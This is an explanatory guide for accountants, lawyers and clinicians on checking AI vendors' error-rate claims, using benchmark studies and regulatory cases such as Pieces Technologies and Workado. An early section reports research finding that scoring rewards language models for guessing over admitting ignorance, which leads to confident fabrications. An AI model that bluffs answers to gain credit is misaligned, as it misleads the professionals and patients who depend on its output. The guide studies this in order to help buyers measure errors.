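# How professional buyers can verify error rates claimed by AI vendors

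## AI tools in accounting, law and medicine, and the accuracy claimed for them

Accounting firms, law firms and clinics buy software that drafts part of their work, such as research memos, visit notes or a month of categorised bank transactions. The software runs on large language models, programs that generate text, and vendors usually describe its accuracy with a figure or phrase, such as "97.8%" or "hallucination-free". A hallucination is, broadly, content that the tool made up or that its sources do not support, though vendors and researchers define the term differently. To verify an accuracy claim, buyers have to find out how often the tool makes mistakes on their own work, which may differ a good deal from the work the vendor tested it on.

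### What the tools do

Legal AI tools answer research questions with citations to cases and statutes, sort large document collections for relevance to a lawsuit or transaction, and draft contracts and briefs. Publishers that own legal databases, such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, sell these tools, as do younger companies such as Harvey and Legora.

Clinics buy AI scribes, which record the conversation between doctor and patient and turn it into a draft note. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, distinguishes transcription, which only has to be faithful to what people said, from writing the note, which requires judgment about what is clinically relevant and what can safely be left out. The doctor then edits the draft and signs it. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), one geriatrician said the tool let him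 look patients in the eye and got him home half an hour earlier.

In accounting, the tools categorise transactions, match invoices to purchase orders and receipts, and help close the books at month-end. Many vendors call them agents, meaning that the model carries out a series of steps with other software rather than only answering a question. A consultant quoted by ICAEW, the English and Welsh chartered accountants' institute, described an agent that matches thousands of invoices and passes on only the mismatches. Workday's *Meet Accounting Agent* advertises a product that runs controls continuously and gathers evidence for auditors. In Accounting Today's *Digits says its AI agents can automate 95% of bookkeeping*, the bookkeeping vendor said its software sends low-confidence items to an inbox for a person to categorise. Unlike a doctor, who sees the whole draft note, an accountant who works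 from the inbox sees only those items, so a high-confidence mistake goes into the ledger unread.

### Why fluent text can be false

A large language model learns from an enormous body of text which words are likely to follow which, and it writes by producing likely continuations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this procedure would generate errors even if every training document were true, because producing a valid statement is at least as hard as judging whether a statement is valid. A model can learn to judge facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but not facts that follow none, such as people's birthdays, so it produces false statements about them that look like true ones. They derive a minimum error rate for a model that has completed only this first stage of training. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training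 text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The details of an obscure appellate decision, like birthdays, mostly cannot be inferred from a pattern.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues asked an openly available model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

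Vendors' main remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component finds relevant passages in a collection of documents, such as a case-law database or a firm's own files, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its input. This helps a great deal because the model no longer has to rely on what it learned in training. However, according to *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), grounding answers in retrieved passages reduces invented content but does not eliminate it, and readers cannot tell from the writing which dates or figures are invented.

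Some errors start in the search. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports a test in which leading legal research tools gave hallucinated answers to at least one query in six. It describes searches that returned passages resembling the question but not governing it. One tool recited the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions, which the US Supreme Court had overruled. Errors can also arise in the writing, even after a successful search. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent-based retrieval systems, lists passages that are on topic but insufficient, documents that contradict one another, and models' tendency to overlook material in the middle of a long input. Agents compound these errors because a false statement from one step becomes input for the next.

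The language model and the search method also interact in ways that are hard to predict. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) paired four language models with two search methods and asked each pair 149 questions about European data protection law. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. With the first search method, GPT-5 hallucinated in 20.1% of answers and the older GPT-4 in 30.9%. With the second, GPT-5 did worse, at 36.2% against 20.1% for GPT-4. A buyer can therefore infer rather little about a product's error rate from the model it runs on.

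Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, measured how web search, also a form of retrieval, affects hallucination rates. They asked models difficult questions over several turns, required citations, and checked whether each cited source existed and supported the claim. Search cut the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%. Its rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical guidelines, but only from 44.8% to 33.0% on legal questions, where GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode did slightly worse with search than without. The questions were deliberately hard and the vendors have since released newer models, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary work today. The difference between fields is more useful, because it means a gain shown in one profession may not carry over to another.

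The evidence is mixed on whether newer models will close the gap. Fan and colleagues found that more capable models hallucinated less within each family they compared. But *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall. In that evaluation, GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version from mid-2024. Both findings may well be right, since the tasks differed.

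### The basic kinds of error

Made-up content is the kind of error that reaches the newspapers, such as a case no court decided or a quotation no judge wrote. In medicine it can look more ordinary. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a draft note from the University of California, Davis, with an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

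A misgrounded answer cites a real source that does not support the statement attached to it. This error is a particular concern for lawyers. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that showing a citation is real establishes very little, because the authority must support the proposition in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and at the right stage of a case. A quick database search exposes an invented case, but someone has to read the source to find a misgrounded citation. Misgrounding also seems harder to reduce. On research questions, Fan and colleagues found that web search reduced the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference to 7.0%, but 29.5% still had content that the source did not support.

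Omissions are even harder to catch, because only someone who was in the room or has the recording can tell what is missing. The Davis physicians, asked what they would have included had they written the notes themselves, found omissions in 64 of 356 drafts (18%) and made-up content in 41 (11.5%). One draft left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.

AI tools also get details wrong, such as a drug, a dose, a person or an amount. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe in a cardiology clinic that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care. That error is harmless because it is absurd, but plausible errors are worse. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that, in simulated medication histories, a 145 mg strength was written down as 160 mg and a prawn allergy as no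 known allergy. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described a spouse's transplant appearing in the patient's own history. In accounting, the mistake is often one of scale, with thousands read as millions. Researchers who tested AI on company filings told Thomson Reuters that putting the figures in a structured, machine-readable format nearly eliminated such errors.

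These categories overlap, and researchers classify the same mistake differently. Taylor and colleagues use "accidental inclusion" for real information from the visit that the scribe misattributed, and "hallucination" only for things nobody discussed. Under their definitions, the spouse's transplant would not count as a hallucination if someone mentioned it during the visit. A vendor using the same definitions could report a low hallucination rate for a tool that regularly mixes up who has which disease.

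### Why the buyer is badly placed

The products are closed to outside inspection. Stanford HAI complained in 2024 that legal vendors gave researchers no systematic access, published few details about their models and reported no evaluation results. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* similarly says that scribe models are proprietary and vary between products, so outsiders can judge them only by their output. According to Stanford HAI, the law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing one product but developed no hard metrics because checking the answers was so laborious.

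When a vendor publishes an accuracy figure, it has usually chosen the test. Digits compared its bookkeeping product with 13 general-purpose models and with outsourced accountants on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. Insightful Accountant's *Digits releases latest edition of their Beyond the AI Hype benchmark* reports 97.8% accuracy and "zero hallucinations" for the product. An independent panel of accountants set the correct answers, according to Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, which is a strength of the test. But at 97.8% accuracy, 44 of the 2,000 transactions were in the wrong category, so "hallucination" here cannot include miscategorization, the error a bookkeeper would care about most. Digits' *Will AI Replace Accountants?* reports 93.5% accuracy on a larger set of 17,792 transactions and 97.8% "in production". These figures imply error rates of 6.5% and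 2.2% for the same product, which differ by a factor of about three, and a firm whose clients resemble neither set has no obvious reason to prefer one figure to the other.

A model's average score can also hide how well it does on the task a buyer needs. DualEntry, another accounting vendor, tests general-purpose models on eight areas of accounting. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 86.1% overall, five points behind the leader, but 100% on bank reconciliation.

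Models also change, often without the buyer doing anything. Taylor and colleagues warn that a change in the underlying algorithm could degrade the notes, so their health system plans to keep monitoring. When Ontario's auditor general reported errors in all 20 scribe systems approved for public purchase, an emergency physician defending the tools told Glauser that the tests dated from 2024 and that models had improved since. He may be right, but a vendor's favourable figure from 2024 would be equally out of date.

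Professionals remain responsible for the work they produce with AI tools. Bloomberg Government's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports that a California appeal court fined a lawyer 7,500 dollars over a brief with fabricated quotations. The court held that whoever signs a brief is responsible for its contents, whether or not AI produced them. In *LNU v. Blanche*, summarised by the law firm Steptoe, the federal appeal court for the western states suspended two immigration lawyers. It wrote that a competent attorney must do more than confirm that citations are real and roughly on point, and "must also read and reason." *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association (NYSBA), describes a New York case, *LeTennier*, in which counsel argued that 90% of the citations were accurate, but the court still imposed a 5,000-dollar penalty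 for the hallucinations alone. The physician who defended the scribes to Glauser said that regulators likewise leave doctors responsible for verifying each note.

*Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The number of these matters is growing, but it cannot be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right.

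### From "hallucination-free" to "trust but verify"

Lawyers in such cases often explain that they believed the vendor. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* examines the promises in archived copies of vendors' web pages. The clearest case is LexisNexis, which launched Lexis+ AI in late 2023 with "linked hallucination-free legal citations" and repeated the phrase in the title of a blog post the following spring. LexisNexis has since replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title and removed the opening paragraph containing the original claim, although the page's address still contains the old wording. Before the change, a party in a US case had quoted that paragraph to the court to justify relying on the tool. The court fined the attorney $3,500 and ordered them to inform the bar.

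The post claimed only that the linked citations were free of hallucination, and it expressly did not promise perfection. Read narrowly, the claim means that each cited case exists, not that the case supports the sentence citing it, so a misgrounded answer would not contradict it. The attorney who quoted the post evidently read the claim more broadly, as most buyers would.

Other vendors also softened their claims. Casetext, which developed CoCounsel, said that the product "does not make up facts"; Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext in 2023, later wrote of reducing or minimising hallucinations and told users to verify everything. vLex replaced a passage on "safeguarding against hallucination" with the motto "trust but verify". Harvey is an exception, since LLRX found little sign that it had ever promised perfect output, and it published a benchmark of its hallucination rate in October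 2024. LLRX had expected a simpler pattern of boasts followed by retreats, but conceded that several vendors had been fairly careful from the start. Its review covers only written marketing, and one sanctioned lawyer blamed assurances given in presentations and training sessions, which leave no archived pages to check.

The newer wording is more honest but harder to test. A single invented case would disprove the claim that a tool is "hallucination-free", but the claim that it "minimises hallucinations" is compatible with any number of them. Vendors that tell customers to "trust but verify" leave the checking to them without stating how many errors to expect.

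A buyer who wants that number has to measure it, and the order of the steps matters. The buyer first restates the vendor's phrase as a claim about a specific kind of error on a specific kind of work. Independent tests of the product, or of similar ones, then give a rough idea of what to expect. Next, the buyer sets the highest error rate it will accept before anyone has seen the results of its own test, because a limit chosen afterwards tends to match whatever the tool achieved. Reviewers agree on how to mark outputs and apply those rules to a sample of the buyer's own work that is large enough to support a decision. If the buyer purchases the tool, it keeps sampling, since the vendor can replace the model the following month.

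## Turning a vendor's accuracy figure into a claim that can be tested

A claim that a note-writing tool is "99% accurate" cannot be judged true or false until the vendor explains what it counted. An invented example of a testable claim is: "In March 2026, version 4.1 of the tool drafted notes for 1,200 routine visits at three family practices. Two doctors compared each unedited draft with the recording of the visit. In 1% of the drafts, they found a made-up or wrong statement that could have changed the patient's treatment." A buyer can repeat that test, dispute how the doctors marked the drafts, or see that the result may not apply to its own clinic because, for example, most of its patients are children with heart defects.

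### The parts of an error rate

An error rate is the number of errors of a stated kind divided by the number of units checked. The unit might be a word, a sentence, a citation, a ledger entry or a whole note, and the choice can change the result greatly. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes that a language model had written from mock primary care consultations. The doctors found hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the transcript, in 191 of 12,999 sentences. This is a rate of 1.47% per sentence, or 42 hallucinated sentences for every 100 notes. The omission rate was 3.45%, but the researchers divided by the number of sentences in the transcripts, which was almost four times the number in the notes. The model left out nearly four relevant things per note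 on average.

The vendor also has to define what counts as an error. In *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, sorts statements into five levels of support, from directly supported to contradicted. If a doctor and patient discuss continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a note that mentions diabetes makes what Abridge calls a reasonable inference, even though neither of them said the word. Few doctors would object to that inference, but Abridge also has a category for questionable inferences, where other readings are plausible. A vendor can lower its reported hallucination rate by not counting these as errors.

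Many vendors count only serious errors, so their rates depend on how they define "serious". Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. Of the 191 hallucinations, 84 were major, so counting only those lowers the rate to 0.65% of sentences. Abridge reserves "major" for errors that would probably harm care or could well lead to substantial harm, and grades lesser risks as moderate. A wrong statement that might prompt an unnecessary blood test could therefore be major for Asgari and colleagues and moderate for Abridge. Legal vendors must also decide which errors are serious. In an example from Thomson Reuters (2024), an automated grader, a language model that marks another model's output, passed the short answer "Yes, with notice" where the reference answer specified 30 days' written notice. It treated the difference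 as minor because the 30 days appeared elsewhere in the response. The difference might matter more to a lawyer who sent a client only the short answer.

Refusals and blank answers can also change an accuracy figure. Suppose a research tool receives 100 questions, answers 72 correctly and 8 incorrectly, and declines the other 20. Its vendor could report 90% accuracy on the questions the tool answered or 72% on all of them. Both figures are correct, but a firm that needs answers to all 100 questions should know that the tool declined 20.

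An error rate also depends on whether anyone corrected the outputs before the vendor counted the errors. The rate after human review, called the residual error rate, equals the tool's error rate times the share of errors that reviewers don't correct. If a tool makes an error in 5% of notes and reviewers correct 80% of those errors, 1% of notes still contain one. A vendor that advertises the 1% is taking credit for its customers' work, and a clinic with more hurried doctors will have a higher rate.

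A product's error rate can change substantially between versions. Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments of 25 consultations each, changing the instructions and workflow between them. In one experiment the model made 4 major hallucinations. It made 25 when the researchers told it to extract a list of facts before writing the note, and 1 with a different set of instructions. The overall rate of 1.47% averages all these configurations, and a vendor could make a similar change to its instructions while keeping the same model and product name.

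Finally, the buyer needs to know how many cases the vendor checked and who reviewed them. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors review each note and a senior clinician settle their disagreements. A vendor could report a percentage to as many decimal places after having one employee check 40 notes.

### One set of notes, several honest rates

In this invented example, a tool drafts 1,000 notes, each with 30 statements and 300 words. Reviewers find 150 wrong statements, spread over 120 notes, and count 180 wrong words in them. Fifteen notes contain one severe error each. Another 150 notes contain no wrong statement but omit something important. The doctors who sign the notes catch nine of the severe errors.

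| What the vendor counts | Errors | Units | Error rate | Stated as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong words | 180 | 300,000 | 0.06% | 99.94% |
| Wrong statements | 150 | 30,000 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Notes with a severe error left after review | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Notes with a severe error before review | 15 | 1,000 | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Notes with any wrong statement | 120 | 1,000 | 12% | 88% |
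| Notes with a wrong statement or an important omission | 270 | 1,000 | 27% | 73% |

A vendor could truthfully report any of these accuracy figures. Doctors sign whole notes, so the rates per note are closest to what they experience. Rates per statement are also less useful because a tool can improve them by writing more. If it added ten true but pointless statements to every note without correcting any errors, its error rate per statement would fall from 0.5% to 0.375%.

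Buyers cannot convert between an error rate per statement and an error rate per note without knowing how the errors cluster. The 150 wrong statements might be spread across 150 notes or concentrated in ten, so the buyer should ask for the counts as well as the percentage.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records, announced that it had generated more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. A line above the announcement gave the same rate as a proportion, "<.001". The state of Texas later investigated advertising that put the severe rate at less than 1 per 100,000, or 0.001%, which is a hundred times lower. The two claims are easy to confuse in print because .001 and .001% differ only by a percent sign. Pieces may have improved its product a hundredfold,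 or someone may have misplaced a decimal. Neither the company's public response nor the state's announcement explains the difference.

The unit was also unclear. The chief executive's stated goal was fewer than one error per million summaries, so the company was presumably counting summaries. But D Magazine described a 150-word summary that the software updated every two minutes, and the first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 each. If the software repeated the same wrong diagnosis in all 14, a reviewer could count one error or 14. D Magazine also reported that software flagged questionable summaries for the company's own physicians to check, so the rate may have been measured after their corrections. The magazine omitted the word "severe" and wrote that 0.1% of summaries had errors, and many hospital buyers probably read the claim the same way.

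In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General said in a press release that Pieces Technologies' figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* also lists a "critical" hallucination rate of under 0.001% among the advertised claims, the same number as the rate for severe hallucinations. The press release did not include an error rate from the attorney general.

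Pieces denied any wrongdoing. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reproduces the company's response, in which it objected that the agreement did not mention safety and concerned only how it reported hallucinations under its own severity classification. The company added that the industry had no common classification for such summaries. That is a fair point, but it is also a reason to publish the definitions. The parties settled through an assurance of voluntary compliance, which is not an admission of a violation under the Texas statute, as reproduced by FindLaw. The case therefore did not establish whether the rate was false, and the state imposed no penalty, although the law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

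The settlement's terms are more useful to buyers than the allegation. For five years, Pieces must either define any metric it advertises and explain how it is calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*. Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and risks, and give them what they need to "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy", in the words of the agreement quoted in Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The obligations run through 2029, according to Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (2024), though Pieces said the state could agree to end them after a year.

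To support a severe error rate below 1 per 100,000 at 95% confidence, an auditor would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, a check of 100,000 summaries would still have a 37% chance of finding none. With 300,000 summaries, that chance falls to 5%. A single severe error would raise the requirement to about 474,000 summaries. At five minutes each, 300,000 summaries would take one doctor 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. Testing the original claim of less than 0.1% would take about 3,000 summaries and 250 hours, which a company could manage.

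Pieces had produced enough summaries to test its claimed error rate. Fierce Healthcare put the total at more than 5.4 million by the time of the settlement. But a hospital would have needed to ask how many of them a qualified person had compared with the patient's record. User complaints can't replace that comparison, because doctors can report only the errors they notice.

### Accuracy, recall, precision and specificity

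Some tools sort items instead of drafting text. For example, they mark documents as relevant to a lawsuit or invoices as duplicates. Such a tool can miss items it should flag or flag items it shouldn't, and a single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error.

Suppose 200 of a firm's 10,000 invoices are duplicates. The tool flags 390 invoices, of which 194 are duplicates (true positives, TP) and 196 are genuine (false positives, FP). It misses 6 duplicates (false negatives, FN) and does not flag the other 9,604 genuine invoices (true negatives, TN).

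| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all invoices sorted correctly | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 98.0% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of the duplicates that the tool flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 97.0% |
| Precision | Share of the flagged invoices that were duplicates | TP / (TP + FP) | 49.7% |
| Specificity | Share of the genuine invoices that the tool left alone | TN / (TN + FP) | 98.0% |

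Three of the results look excellent, but half the flags are false alarms. Accuracy is especially misleading here, because software that never flagged anything would also score 98.0%. Precision depends heavily on how common the problem is. If only 20 of the 10,000 invoices were duplicates and the tool kept the same recall and specificity, about 9% of its flags would be right. A precision figure from a client with messy books is therefore a poor guide to the tool's precision for a client with fewer duplicates.

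Abridge's paper reports that its system caught 97% of "confabulations", against 82% for the general-purpose model GPT-4o. The 97% is the recall of a detector that checks first drafts for unsupported statements, measured on Abridge's own test set, which includes statements deliberately altered to be wrong. A hurried buyer could easily mistake it for the accuracy of the finished notes. To calculate that accuracy, a clinic would need to know how many unsupported statements the first drafts contain and how many the system corrects. It would also want the detector's precision, since the system can delete statements it flags as unsupported, and deleting a true one creates an omission.

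### Workado and the wrong test population

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case against Workado in which the central issue was which texts the company's AI-writing detector had been tested on. Workado advertised the detector as 98% accurate, but when the FTC announced the case, it put the accuracy on general-purpose content at 53%.

According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the model behind Workado's AI-text detector for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and posted their test results online. The model scored 98.3% on academic text, and Workado used that figure to sell the detector to marketers, whose blog posts and advertising copy differ greatly from abstracts. The FTC alleged that Workado had never tested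 the detector on such text, although the students had published the model's results on non-academic writing. A customer would have found the problem without running any test by asking which texts the 98.3% referred to.

The regulator's 53% needs the same questions as the vendor's misleading figure, because it is the detector's recall, not its accuracy as defined above. According to the complaint, the detector recognised 53.2% of AI-written texts outside academia, and its best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5%. If both figures came from the same test and half the texts were human-written, the detector must have recognised about 96% of the human ones, whereas a coin toss would have wrongly flagged half of them. The low recall matters to a marketer checking whether AI-written copy would be detected, and for that purpose the comparison with a coin toss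 is reasonable. A student worried about a false accusation would care more about specificity.

### CoCoBench: better than the expert on nearly 40% of tasks

Thomson Reuters makes a more sophisticated claim for CoCounsel Legal, its legal research and drafting product. *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) describes the company's internal benchmark, CoCoBench, as hundreds of tasks written by attorneys, each with source documents and a reference answer that attorneys drafted and reviewed. In August, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reported results on 50 complex tasks that would take a lawyer an estimated six hours on average. CoCounsel finished each in under eight minutes, and experienced attorneys judged its response stronger than the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks.

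This is an impressive result, and the tasks are much closer to legal practice than bar exam questions. In one, the tool must read an antitrust complaint and write the client a memo on possible defences. But nearly 40% of 50 tasks is about 19, and the announcement does not describe the other 31. The attorneys may have judged some responses equal to the expert's, others slightly worse and a few unusable. Any unusable responses would matter more than the 19 wins to a firm deciding how closely to supervise the tool.

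The share of wins is also compatible with a wide range of error rates, even on these 50 tasks, because it records the attorneys' preferences rather than the number of errors. The attorneys assessed correctness, completeness, readability and overall fitness for use, so a memo could win because it was more thorough or better organised and still cite a case that does not support its argument. A memo with no errors could lose to an excellent reference answer.

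Buyers should also ask how Thomson Reuters chose the 50 tasks from the hundreds it has, and whether the attorneys knew which response came from CoCounsel. The company's editors help write the benchmark tasks, and CoCounsel also draws on the guidance they publish. It may therefore do better on the kinds of problems those editors cover than on a firm's more unusual matters.

The benchmark does seem to collect what a buyer needs. It separates properly supported claims from those with no citation, faulty reasoning, an invented authority or the wrong source. The wrong-source category corresponds to misgrounded answers, and CoCoBench further distinguishes passages that offer partial support from those that offer none. As Alexander points out, a single accuracy score would hide these distinctions. The August announcement lists the categories without the number of claims in each. If Thomson Reuters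 published those counts for the 50 tasks, a firm could calculate a misgrounding rate per citation and check it on its own memos.

### What vendors have to disclose

In the Pieces and Workado cases, the authorities acted because the companies had advertised specific figures. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices, and in its complaint against Workado, the FTC treated a performance claim as unlawful if the company lacked evidence for it at the time. A buyer can therefore reasonably ask what evidence the vendor had when it published its figure. But neither case required vendors that advertise no accuracy figure to measure or publish one, which gives cautious vendors a reason to prefer phrases like "minimises hallucinations".

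The more specific duties bind only the companies concerned, so a bookkeeping or legal research vendor has no obligations under the FTC's final order against Workado. That order bars Workado from advertising the effectiveness of its AI detection products without competent and reliable evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) specifies that the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, and that Workado must describe it on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions. Rules on AI or medical software may add duties in some places, and the buyer's lawyers should check which ones apply.

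Kelley Drye suggests that businesses vetting AI vendors turn the terms of the Pieces settlement into questions. A buyer can ask them before signing, and a warranty can later make the answers binding.

### What to ask the vendor for

- The number of errors and the number of units checked, as whole numbers, with the unit named.
- A written definition of each kind of error, including whether omissions, misgrounded citations and questionable inferences count.
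- The severity grades, with real examples that fell just above and just below the cut-off.
- A description of the test tasks: where they came from, who chose them, and which kinds of work the vendor left out.
- The number of refusals, blank answers and failed runs, and how the vendor scored them.
- Whether anyone, including the vendor's own staff, corrected the outputs before marking, and the error rate before those corrections.
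- The product version, underlying model and date of the test, with a list of changes since then.
- Who marked the outputs, who paid them, whether they knew which outputs came from the product, and how often they disagreed.
- For tools that flag or sort items, the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.
- The full report of any independent audit, including what the auditor did not test.
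- The vendor's list of known limitations and of uses that make errors more likely.
- A sample of the marked outputs with their source documents, so that the buyer's own staff can mark them again.

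## Reading independent benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to several tools and score by the same rules. If the testers are independent of the vendors, a buyer can use the results to judge whether an advertised error rate is plausible and which products deserve a trial. The results rarely measure the error rate a tool would have on the buyer's own work, because the testers usually used different tasks and an earlier version of the product.

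Legal research is the best-documented case. Its three headline results can all be true, although they seem to contradict one another. In 2024, Stanford researchers found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers from leading products. In October 2025, a testing company reported that AI products had outscored lawyers. Five months later, another Stanford team found that two leading products got 36% and 42% of its yes-or-no questions wrong.

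### The Stanford study of 2024

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) fully describe the test behind Stanford HAI's one-in-six figure in *Hallucination-Free?*. They prepared 202 questions about US law and registered them before the test, so nobody could accuse them of keeping only the questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

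The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that didn't support its claim. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, gave an irrelevant answer or cited nothing for its key statements. They counted everything else as accurate, including correct answers that left part of the question unanswered.

By these rules, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Its answers averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to include a false statement. A second Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. If we exclude incomplete answers, nearly half of Ask Practical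 Law AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

Whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI offered a real case with a real citation. That answer is consistent with LexisNexis's promise of hallucination-free linked citations, but it is useless to a lawyer.

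The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI, which searches case law and statutes, with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practice guides written by Thomson Reuters' editors. It did not include Westlaw's tool. In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), a trade-press report, Thomson Reuters objected that the study had not used Ask Practical Law AI as intended. The researchers answered that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. LawNext's *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024) adds that the researchers had quoted an executive's claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations without mentioning that he was talking about the product they had not tested. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the revised version included the 33% figure for Westlaw. Both sides had a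 point, but a law firm that read only the first version would have learned nothing about the Westlaw product it was most likely to buy.

LexisNexis executive Jeff Pfeifer disputed the study, telling Artificial Lawyer that the company's own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. But LexisNexis also advertised the study's finding that its product was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI, on a page titled *Stanford study finds Lexis+ AI provides accurate responses*. The company acknowledged there that the comparison was not a true head-to-head.

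Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that internal tests had found the tool approximately 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers had graded each answer, and a more senior one had settled disagreements. He suspected that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely or never ask. That is a reasonable objection, and the researchers had written that they chose hard questions and were not estimating the rate in everyday use. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because they also found high hallucination rates on the general research questions. Dahn did not define accuracy, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the answers Stanford counted as errors its graders would have accepted. A few weeks later, Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, proposed that everyone talk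 about "errors" instead, because people often use "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. Buyers would benefit from doing the same.

None of these rates describes a product on sale today. The researchers collected the answers between March and May 2024, and noticed Lexis+ AI's responses changing even in that period. LexisNexis released a second-generation version in late April, after the researchers had finished testing the first. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced many times. But the journal version came out in 2025, and in August 2026 Das and colleagues still cited the one-in-six result as the finding of a recent study, so a buyer could easily mistake it for a current figure. The study's definitions and the kinds of error it describes are still much more relevant than its percentages.

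### Lawyers and AI products in the Vals reports

Vals AI, a US company that tests AI systems, published its first comparison of legal products in February 2025. It covered seven tasks, such as summarising documents and redlining contracts, but not legal research. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), software did the marking.

The research report followed in October, and this time people marked the answers. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compares three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with practising lawyers on 200 US research questions, one of which the testers later dropped. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss wrote the questions and reference answers. A US firm supplied the lawyers, who had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians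 marked each answer without being told who or what had produced it, and a third checked every score of zero.

The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Accuracy made up 50% of this score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. On accuracy alone, the legal products scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal products' advantage over ChatGPT was in their sources, for which they averaged six points more.

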